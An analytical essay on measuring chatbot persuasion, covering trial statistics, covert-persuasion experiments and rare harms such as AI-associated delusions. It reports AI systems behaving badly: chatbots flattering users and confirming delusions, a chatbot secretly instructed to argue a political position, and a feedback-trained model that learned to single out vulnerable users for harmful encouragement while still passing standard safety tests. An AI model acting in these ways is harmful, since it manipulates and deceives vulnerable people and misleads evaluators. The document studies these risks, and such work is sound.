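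Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, examined whether small average effects hid strong effects in particular circumstances. They tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people, and found small effects whatever the viewer's party or the advertisement's sender.

Comparisons between samples provide further support. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) found that survey experiments gave very similar results in convenience samples and other samples, although the participants clearly differed. They attribute this to low variation in treatment effects. If young people were much easier to persuade than old people, for example, a sample with more young people should show a larger average effect.

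This is good evidence against large differences between the kinds of people the studies compared, but it does not establish that individuals within those groups respond alike. If 5% of every group moves by 60 points and the rest don't move, each sample will show an average effect of 3 points, whatever its mix of ages and parties. The same problem affects the claim about backfire. In population C, 40% of people move 12 points away from the message, but if they are spread evenly across the groups, every group will show an average move of 3 points towards it.

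The strongest argument for uniform effects is that people who reverse their opinions after one conversation probably differ from others in some way, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were spread evenly across subgroups. A large study that measured the right characteristic should find a difference. This makes populations B and C less likely, but doesn't rule them out. When people who trusted AI were four times as likely to have a large effect, the subgroup effects were only 4.8 and 1.2 points. Researchers could easily interpret that gap as a modest difference in how far everyone moved.

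In a discussion of the book, Mutz and Druckman considered whether people who move in parallel can ever reach agreement. The averages of two parties can move in parallel and stay equally far apart while some members of one party come to agree with the other. In population B, one in twenty opponents would move that far, although the average opponent and the average supporter would each move only 3 points.

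The advertising results may also apply less well to chatbots. Everyone in an advertising experiment sees the same message, while a chatbot writes a different one for each person and responds to their objections. Some participants may therefore receive a much better argument than others with the same age, politics and trust in AI. This would make the effects vary more within subgroups even if people were equally easy to persuade.

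## Repeated trials on the same person

Suppose 5% of the people in a trial change their opinion by 60 points after talking with a chatbot. These may be people who would reverse their opinion whenever a chatbot argued with them, whatever the topic. Or everyone may have a 5% chance of reversing an opinion in any conversation, because the chatbot sometimes finds an argument the person can't answer. If each participant has only one conversation, both cases produce the same results, and researchers couldn't tell them apart even if they measured every individual effect perfectly.

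Ten conversations on ten topics would:

| Large changes in ten conversations | The same 5% every time | A 5% chance for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% of people | 60% |
| One | 0% | 32% |
| Two | 0% | 7% |
| Three or more | 5% (all ten) | 1% |

In the first case, most people are safe however often they use the chatbot, and anyone who can identify the 5% could protect or exploit them. In the second case, nobody is especially vulnerable, but 40% of people would reverse at least one opinion within ten conversations.

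### Separating the person from the topic

Real populations are probably somewhere between these two cases. A simple model describes the change $d_{ijk}$ that person $i$ shows in conversation $k$ about topic $j$, counted towards the chatbot's position:

$$d_{ijk} = \mu + p_i + t_j + (pt)_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

The average change is $\mu$. The person term $p_i$ is how much more or less than average this person moves across topics, and the topic term $t_j$ is how much more or less than average people move on this topic. The person-by-topic term $(pt)_{ij}$ covers differences between topics that are particular to the person, such as being stubborn about immigration but easy to move on tax. The remaining term, $e_{ijk}$, is response noise plus luck in how the conversation went.

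Each term has a variance, and the share due to stable differences between people is

$$\text{person share} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_t^2 + \sigma_{pt}^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If the first three terms each have a standard deviation of 5 points and the last has a standard deviation of 15, the share is 25/300, or about 8%. Researchers would then learn very little from a single conversation about how persuadable someone is in general.

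Averaging over several topics helps. If everyone discusses the same $n$ topics, the topic term no longer affects comparisons between people, and the reliability of a person's average change is

$$R_n = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + (\sigma_{pt}^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n}$$

This is like the test-retest reliability of a rating, but for how far people move rather than what they believe. With the numbers above, it equals $n/(n+10)$ for $n$ conversations, which is 9% for one, 50% for ten and 80% for forty.

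Each person's conversations have to cover different topics. If all ten are about immigration, the person-by-topic term never averages out, and someone who is easy to persuade only on immigration looks easy to persuade on everything.

### Shrinking individual estimates toward the average

The person with the largest change in a trial usually had some luck as well. The best estimate of how far person $i$ generally moves is therefore closer to the population average than their own average $\bar d_i$ is:

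$$\text{estimate}_i = \mu + R_n(\bar d_i - \mu)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It follows the same logic as the formula for regression to the mean in a single rating. Here is the estimate for someone whose average change is 23 points, in a population where the average is 3:

| Conversations | Reliability | Best estimate for this person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 0.33 | 9.7 |
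| 10 | 0.50 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 19 |

The formula works well if persuadability follows a bell curve, but it can be badly wrong when a minority is strongly affected. Take the population in which the same 5% always move by 60 points and nobody else moves, with a noise standard deviation of 15. One conversation has a reliability of 0.43, so the formula turns an observed rise of 60 into an estimate of 28. But everyone's true effect is either 0 or 60, and the probability that this person's is 60 is above 99%. Researchers looking for a minority should therefore plot the unshrunk averages too, or fit a model that allows for a separate group.

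### Control conversations and carry-over

Some people revise their answers regardless of what they have just heard. If a participant always gives a more moderate second rating, and the chatbot always argues against their first one, this habit looks like persuadability. To correct for it, researchers can also give each person unrelated conversations and subtract the average change in rating after them. With enough conversations of both kinds, they can estimate the average effect of persuasion on one person across topics, which they can't do from a single conversation.

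Using half of a person's conversations as unrelated controls roughly doubles the noise. Its standard deviation is 4.7 points in the average of ten persuasive conversations, but 9.5 points in the difference between five persuasive and five unrelated ones. Randomizing which side the chatbot argues on each topic loses less precision, because every conversation still provides information about persuasion. A person's tendency to drift upward or toward the middle of the scale then shifts answers toward the chatbot's side about as often as away from it. Neither design can remove the effect of people politely agreeing with whoever argued last.

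Both designs also assume that one conversation doesn't change the next. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions in a row with an AI advisor. In their first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. An advisor that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation but only 35% in the fourth, while the rate for an advisor that was always right rose from 80% to 95%. In the second experiment, nobody got feedback, and the success rates showed no clear trend.

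Across the experiments, the AI also gave up its assigned position more often in fifth conversations (9.0%) than in first ones (0.8%), although in one experiment the last question was the hardest to argue. The model had all five conversations in its memory, so starting a fresh chat each time might reduce this.

Waiting longer between trials may not prevent carryover. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over a month of repeated conversations. Henderson, Simons and Barr found that reading a statement still made it seem truer a month later. Randomizing the order of topics spreads such effects evenly across topics, but some people may still carry over more than others, and the model's person term would include that difference.

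### Evidence for stable susceptibility

Researchers can test how persuadable people are in general by giving them several persuasive messages and adding up how far they move. Suppose a test has ten messages and its total score has a reliability of 0.81. Working backward with the standard formula for test length gives the reliability of a single message:

$$R_1 = \frac{0.81}{10 - 9 \times 0.81} \approx 0.30$$

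So about 30% of the differences between people in their response to one message would recur with other messages, much more than the 9% in the example above. Some of this consistency could come from response habits, because someone who tends to agree with whatever they read would also score high every time. The reliability also wouldn't show the shape of the distribution, since it could be 0.81 whether persuadability followed a bell curve or a few people accounted for most of the differences.

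Some evidence on the shape comes from research on the truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable if you have seen it before. Participants rate both repeated and new statements, so each person's ratings of new statements serve as a control. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De keersmaecker et al., 2025) reports two experiments, one with 113 people in Belgium and one with 430 in the UK. Each had five sessions over 33 days, and together they produced 108,600 judgments, an average of 200 per person.

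The differences between people were reliable and lasted across sessions. Many participants had a stable effect close to zero, relatively few had a large one, and nobody showed a meaningful effect in the opposite direction. According to an earlier version of the abstract, a preference for easily processed information predicted these differences only modestly.

*Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) seems to contradict this. In the first experiment, 166 people rated 20 repeated and 20 new statements on a six-point scale. About a week later, they did the same with different statements. Repetition raised ratings by an average of 0.19 points in the first session and 0.18 in the second. But the size of a person's effect in one session was almost unrelated to its size in the other (correlation 0.04, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.19). In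 a second experiment, 116 students rated the same statements twice, and the correlation was 0.12.

However, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that people don't differ. In a pretest, ratings of a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If noise in the experiment was similar, the difference between a person's average ratings of 20 repeated and 20 new statements had a standard error of about 0.44 points, more than twice the average effect. Even if the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.19 across people, as large as the average effect, the expected correlation would be only about 0.16, which is inside the interval.

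The same noise makes some people appear to have become more sceptical through repetition. In the first session, 64% of participants rated repeated statements higher than new ones. With this much noise, about 67% would do so even if the effect were exactly 0.19 for everyone, so repetition need not have done nothing or backfired for the remaining third or so.

Calio and colleagues accept that stable differences between people may exist and that the usual measures are too noisy to find them. They point out that De keersmaecker and colleagues used more sessions, a shorter delay before the truth judgments, and a statistical model that estimates the variation between people directly. The model may matter most, because it separates true variation from noise, while a correlation between two noisy scores mixes them.

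*A Psychometrics of Individual Differences in the Truth Effect* compares many data sets and finds that reliability depends on both the number of trials and the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how much people truly differ relative to the noise in one trial. This ratio varies considerably between studies, and where it is low, adding trials doesn't always help enough. In chatbot studies, a better belief measure could therefore improve reliability more than several extra conversations.

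It is less clear whether anyone reacts against repetition. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, reanalysed eight data sets with a model that allows for noise and still found a minority who reliably rated repeated statements as less true. The longitudinal experiments found no such group. They are stronger evidence on whether a reversal is a lasting trait, because they retested the same people over several weeks.

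In the longitudinal experiments, many people showed effects near zero and a few showed large ones, which is roughly the pattern a strongly affected minority would produce. But these experiments repeated statements rather than arguing for them, and studies like these typically use trivia that people have no firm opinion about. The large truth effects are also large only compared with a small average, and they are far from a 60-point reversal on a political question.

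### Who resists an AI advisor

Jones and colleagues asked participants 30 questions with right answers, mostly in physics, probability and logic, and had them rate their confidence. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor that argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. In the last conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's initial answer.

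In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. The advisor persuaded 79% of participants in the first experiment, where about 40% would have switched by chance, and roughly 89% in the second. In the third experiment, the advisor argued against the correct answer that the participant was most confident about, and still succeeded in 42% of conversations. Persuasion on the questions participants felt unsure about was therefore typical rather than limited to a susceptible minority.

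After the conversations in the first three experiments, participants completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire. Its results were weak and inconsistent within single experiments. When Jones and colleagues pooled all three, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the advisor's answer (P = 0.005), and their confidence moved 3.0 points further toward it. Because they answered the questionnaire afterward, some people may have described themselves as persuadable because an AI had just persuaded them.

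Most of the association came from need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People one standard deviation higher on this trait were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give in. Of the ten subscales, only this one was still significantly associated with confidence change after correction for multiple tests, and its association with switching answers was just short of significance (P = 0.054).

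People who considered themselves knowledgeable in a field gave more accurate and more confident first answers, but the advisor changed their minds about as often as anyone else's. This may be because resisting a fluent, detailed argument requires a willingness to check it, which expertise doesn't guarantee.

The situation mattered far more than these traits. In the third experiment, participants who got feedback gave in to a previously reliable advisor 67% of the time and to a previously unreliable one 21% of the time. That 46-point gap is about six times the difference between people two standard deviations apart on the susceptibility scale.

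### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, describe a public dataset of 3,080 conversations from spring 2025. In it, 770 Italian adults each talked with an AI once a week for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral, and kept the same model and the same topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) throughout. The models had instructions to point out fallacies in the user's opening argument, but not to defend a fixed position.

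After each session, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They did not rate their opinion before the conversation, and nobody had unrelated conversations for comparison. The dataset therefore contains repeated self-reports of change, but it can't be used to measure before-and-after changes or estimate the conversations' effects. The participants were also a selective subset of the 2,644 people who had registered.

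In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of reported opinion change with a separate constant term for each person. Measured characteristics of the people and their conversations explained 17.4% of the variance, and adding the person terms raised this to 55.4%. So stable differences between people that the measured characteristics did not capture accounted for 38% of the variance, and variation within the same person from week to week accounted for about 45%.

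That 38% includes more than the person share from the model above. Because nobody changed topic, it also includes the person-by-topic term and any lasting reaction to the assigned AI. Habits in using the slider contribute too. Answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100, and a participant who left the slider at 50 every week would add to the stable differences without having changed their mind.

Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of reported change, which is consistent with the subgroup effects in the conspiracy and election trials. A machine-learning model explained 34% of the variance in reported change, twice as much as the measured characteristics explained in the other analysis. The 34% would be too high if sessions from the same person were in both the training and the test data, because details such as age and household size can identify a person.

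The paper's title goes well beyond these results. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the rating as people's sense of having been influenced, not as lasting belief change. Most participants who began firmly convinced of their arguments stayed that way. The study had no control group, so the data can't show that the AI persuaded susceptible people or that it failed to persuade the others.

### Whether a questionnaire could find the strongly affected

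The questionnaire results conflict on who is susceptible. People with a higher need for cognition were more resistant in the advisor experiments but reported more change in Italy. Agreeable people also reported more change in Italy, but *A Persuadable Type?* found that they were more likely to resist, in a study of 1,199 Americans who read political information they disagreed with. The Italian results rely on self-reported rather than measured change, which may explain part of the conflict. These questionnaires are not ready to be used for screening, because the same trait predicts susceptibility in one study and resistance in another.

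The susceptibility scale is also a poor predictor of the outcome of any single conversation. With success rates between 30% and 80%, a 3.9-percentage-point difference per standard deviation on the scale accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who gives in. Much of the remaining variation is chance, which no questionnaire could predict, so the scale may be somewhat better at identifying generally persuadable people than this figure suggests.

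Even if confidence is only weakly associated with average movement, it could be more strongly associated with belonging to a rare group that moves much further. Suppose the whole 3.0-point slope for confidence came from 5% of people who move 60 points further than everyone else. This group would have to score an average of one standard deviation above the population mean on the scale, because 0.05 × 60 × 1 = 3. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring tenth of the population would contain 39% of the group, who would make up about one in five people in that tenth. If only half the slope came from the group, the top tenth would contain 22% of the group, who would make up about one in nine people there.

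Even in the better case, the questionnaire would miss most strongly affected people and wrongly flag four others for each one it found. That is too inaccurate for deciding whom to protect, but it might be enough for someone who wants to manipulate people with little effort, since targeting the top tenth would raise the success rate from 5% to 19%. The same slope would appear if there were no strongly affected group and persuadability rose slightly with score across everyone. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

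A second conversation would be far more informative. Suppose 1,000 people talk with a persuasive chatbot, 5% of them move by 60 points, and noise has a standard deviation of 15. About 49 people's scores will then rise by at least 40 points. Researchers could invite these 49 back to discuss a different topic on which their scores have room to rise. If the same people are always strongly affected, about 41 of the 49 will make another large jump. If everyone has the same 5% chance, only two or three will. A result in between, say 15, would suggest that susceptibility depends partly on the topic. Giving half of the returning participants an unrelated conversation instead would show how many of the second jumps come from careless answering.

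## Exposure and rare severe cases in everyday chatbot use

Most persuasion trials give every treated participant a persuasive conversation. In everyday use, many people may never have one, so people who are equally easy to persuade can still differ in how much their beliefs change. Someone whose belief stays the same after months of using a biased chatbot may have resisted its arguments or never heard them.

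### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a persuasive chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and let registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

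One group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions limited the argument to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. Two other groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. During the final survey, one of these two groups (632 people) also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

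Velez and his co-authors expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income. After five weeks only a third had, although participants earned money for each week with at least ten conversations. The researchers then added suggested economic questions and an economics news story to the chatbot for all groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group.

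| | Average effect in standard deviations | In points on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Using the covert chatbot for eight weeks | 0.034 | 1.2 |
| Hearing its argument because of that assignment | 0.068 | 2.4 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 12 |

The last column converts the study's five-point answers to the scale most other trials use. The covert chatbot shifted support for paying every adult $1,500 a month by a net 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

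The covert chatbot's average effect could still hide a strongly affected minority, but it is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.069 standard deviations.

### The effect on people who heard the argument

The figure of 0.068 comes from a division. Let $c$ be the share of people who would hear the chatbot argue its side if they were in the covert group, but not otherwise, and let $\tau_c$ be the average effect on them. Everyone else would either hear the argument in any group or never hear it. If assignment changes attitudes only through hearing the argument, it has no effect on these other people, so

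$$\text{average effect of assignment} = c\,\tau_c + (1-c)\cdot 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau_c = \frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067$$

Velez and colleagues get 0.068 from the unrounded numbers. The 0.51 is the increase in the share of final-survey respondents who heard the argument. It is below 60% mainly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly arguing its assigned side.

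The division also assumes that the hidden instructions did not keep anyone from hearing the argument who would otherwise have heard it. This is safe here, because only about 1% of people in the other groups heard such an argument. A less certain assumption is that assignment affected people only through the argument. The unclear mentions may also have changed some people's views, and the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased, which may have changed how they responded to its other answers. If the unclear mentions were persuasive, the division attributes their effect to too few people, and 0.068 is too high. Dividing by 0.60 instead would give 0.057.

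### Why low exposure explains only part of the gap

If the covert argument had persuaded the people who heard it as much as the open conversation did, 51% exposure would have reduced the effect from 0.36 to about 0.18. The measured effect was less than a fifth of 0.18, so the open conversation was about ten times as effective. Low exposure accounts for a factor of only about two, and weaker persuasion among the people who heard the argument accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

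The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Many participants had also had weeks to forget them, while the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among the quarter of respondents who had discussed a suitable topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the larger effect is only a hint that timing mattered. Some of the open conversation's 0.36 effect could also be politeness towards a chatbot that was obviously trying to persuade.

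A pilot study with the same chatbot shows that hidden instructions can shift attitudes when the topic reliably comes up. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either secretly favored social media or gave a balanced account of it. The biased version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 and no longer clearly above zero.

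More exposure did not detectably produce more persuasion in the main experiment. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard 1.9 persuasive arguments on average, and the third with the fewest heard 0.8, but the effect changed by just −0.003 per standard deviation of predicted openings (interval −0.045 to 0.038). This is only weak evidence against a dose effect, because if every argument had moved people equally, the expected slope would be about 0.014, which is well inside the interval.

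### Trust, heavy use and who has the conversations

People who trusted the chatbot before the covert phase moved by 0.060 standard deviations, and the others by 0.021. The direction matches the conspiracy trials and the Canadian election trial, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.38). That P value implies a standard error of about 0.044, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 or larger, more than three times the overall effect.

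The effect was also larger among the chatbot's heaviest users and among people who had reported moderate use of AI before the study. Most differences between subgroups were not statistically clear. Even if the effect really was larger for heavy users, the reason could be that they saw more arguments, trusted the chatbot more, or were easier to persuade. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot.

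Who has the conversations matters as much as how many people have them. Let $E_i$ be 1 if person $i$ would have a persuasive conversation in everyday use and 0 if not, and let $\tau_i$ be the effect of such a conversation on that person. The average effect in everyday use is then

$$\text{mean}(E_i\,\tau_i) = \text{mean}(E_i)\cdot\text{mean}(\tau_i) + \text{Cov}(E_i, \tau_i)$$

The covariance is positive if susceptible people are more likely to have the conversation. For politics, it may well be negative. The people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. A trial that gives everyone a conversation measures only $\text{mean}(\tau_i)$.

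For delusions, the correlation between susceptibility and exposure is more likely to be positive, since someone who suspects the neighbors of spying may spend hours talking about exactly that. Suppose the relevant conversation would move one person in 100 by 60 points and nobody else at all. It would strongly affect one person in 1,000 if 10% of people had it regardless of susceptibility, but one in 100 if every susceptible person sought it out. A trial that assigned the conversation at random would find an average shift of 0.6 points in both cases.

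### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful conversations by having AI models classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, meaning the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

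Users typically sought out the distortion and built on it. The chatbot more often validated what they already believed than invented something false. Some users described ordinary coincidences as proof of surveillance, and the chatbot replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

"Potential" describes the conversation rather than any change in the user. A person may ignore the chatbot's reply, or may have held the belief for years. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that a distorted belief had taken hold, such as actions based on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Dividing this by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that led to real distortion, because the search also covered conversations with only moderate potential, and many of the 0.048% may come from those.

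Sharma and colleagues consider 0.048% a likely lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. But the true rate could also be lower, since a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if there were no real cases. More than 95% of the AI's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, which suggests it is generally accurate but is little evidence about errors this rare.

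These figures are also shares of conversations. If everyone had 20 conversations that week, the share of users who had a severe one could range from 0.076%, if a few people had all the severe conversations and no others, to 1.5%, if each severe conversation involved a different person. The share would be even lower if many of the severe conversations came from people who talk with a chatbot all day.

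Signs of distorted beliefs and actions were more common when users were vulnerable, attached to the chatbot, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. This doesn't show that vulnerability made the chatbot more persuasive, because people in a crisis may already hold distorted beliefs and bring them up more often. The AI rater also scored vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so a conversation that sounded alarming could score high on both.

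### Estimates for users and patients

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages represent 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that a system for finding such rare cases also flags some people by mistake.

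A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs of psychosis every week, to 3.6%, if different people do each week. Both figures include people whose illness began long before they used ChatGPT.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched clinicians' notes on 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a US medical center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

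Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients (18%) whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis may make people especially vulnerable. But some of the difference could arise because patients who have been in care for years have more notes, and so more chances for a harmless mention of a chatbot. The researchers also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users. But by then far more people were using chatbots, and doctors had begun to ask about them.

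In a similar search in Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the apparent harm they found was mainly worsened delusions. Futurism reports that 181 notes mentioned chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, report possible harm in 38 patients. Fortune (2026) reports that chatbots had eased loneliness in 32 cases.

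| Source | What counts as a case | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | conversations over eight days |
| OpenAI | possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | users in one week |
| Danish records | possible harm from a chatbot | 0.07% | psychiatric patients |
| Bergson and colleagues | chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 0.013% | mental health patients over more than three years |

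The similarity of these rates is mostly a coincidence. Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate converges with OpenAI's, but OpenAI counted signs of psychosis from any cause among all kinds of users. The clinical study counted only cases where a doctor had recorded a patient's chatbot use and the researchers judged that use harmful. Many doctors never ask about chatbot use, so the true share among patients could be much higher.

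Moore and colleagues studied such conversations in the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, using an AI to label all 391,562 messages. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). The logs are the most detailed record of how a chatbot can keep encouraging a delusion over thousands of messages. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The researchers also didn't compare the logs with long conversations that ended well, so similar flattery may be common in those too.

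Even a full transcript can't show how much a chatbot affected a particular person. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. As the title indicates, the doctors attributed the episode to a substance he had taken. Without the chatbot, he might have had much the same delusions, but he might also have accepted treatment sooner. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' chatbot use, states that such evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, and that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis.

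### Chatbots that treat vulnerable users differently

So far, the differences have come from people, but a chatbot may also behave differently with different users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training can produce this. The researchers started with a small safety-trained model. In one setting, it played a therapist to simulated users who told it, for example, that they were tempted to take drugs. Another AI model supplied the users' ratings. The researchers then trained the therapist to give more replies like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down, and repeated the process several times.

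Most simulated users rewarded the model for good advice, but a few rewarded it for encouraging them to act on their temptations. Even when these made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while still treating the rest appropriately. The descriptions hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, but the model also learned to target them without such hints.

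The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. These tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies, and they average over all replies. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but reduced the harmful behavior only slightly in this setting, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

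The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how large the vulnerable group was and what it would reward, so the experiment can't show whether 2% of real people would behave this way. Real users might give fewer ratings, or change their minds after the advice turned out badly. The therapy conversations also consisted of a single reply, and nobody's beliefs or behavior could change as a result. The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out a small group, but not that a chatbot in public use has done so.

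Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. A company that trained a model directly on such ratings would therefore risk rewarding replies with that potential.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with an AI that played users with and without mental health problems. The chatbots' replies were most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and less concerning when the user was mentally healthy. Replies also got worse as conversations went on. Newer models mostly did better than older ones, with xAI's Grok as the exception. The AI playing the user was trying to provoke bad replies, so the scores don't show how often real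 patients receive them. But they suggest that an audit using only healthy users would underestimate the risk.

### Rare harm, tiny averages and the missing baseline

If chatbots created a strong false belief, a shift of 60 points on a 100-point scale, in 0.07% of users, the average would rise by 0.04 points. The margin of error in the eight-week experiment was about 1.2 points in either direction, nearly 30 times as much. The final survey included 1,154 people from the covert group, so at that rate there would be a 45% chance that none of them had such a shift. Even if the survey found no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.26% by the rule of three.

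Persuasion trials are also poorly suited to detecting this kind of harm for reasons other than size. Most involve a single short conversation about a topic the researchers chose, but *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks. The eight-week experiment lasted long enough, but its chatbot promoted a mainstream policy, and its researchers received alerts about unsafe exchanges so they could intervene. Although its tiny average effect is good evidence about the kind of covert political persuasion it tested, it provides almost no evidence about delusions.

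Severe cases would occur at some rate without chatbots. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any product with enough users will have some who are psychotic. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, adds that people with psychosis have built the technology of their time into their delusions for over a century. A person who would once have heard messages in the radio may now believe that a chatbot is conscious, in which case the chatbot supplied the content of the delusion but did not cause the illness.

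The effect of chatbots is therefore the difference between the observed rate of 0.07% and the rate the same people would have had without them. If 0.06% of ChatGPT's users would have shown signs of psychosis or mania anyway, the excess is 0.01% of users, or 80,000 people in a week. If the baseline is 0.07%, the excess is zero, and if it is higher, the chatbot would be preventing cases. OpenAI's estimate has no comparison group, so it is compatible with all three possibilities.

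This is a strong objection to reading 560,000 as the number of people harmed by chatbots, but it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. A chatbot could strengthen the delusions of people who are already psychotic or delay their treatment, and counting how many people have symptoms would miss that harm. In most of the clinical cases, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms.

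A company could measure the excess by introducing a safer version of its chatbot to randomly chosen users first. Detecting a drop from 0.07% to 0.06% would take about a million people in each group. A university could not recruit that many, but they would be a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 update reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but this figure doesn't measure users' health. A trial would need to measure symptoms outside the chat, for example through health records or interviews. Otherwise, a chatbot that discouraged delusional talk might seem to cure people who had only stopped telling it what they believed.
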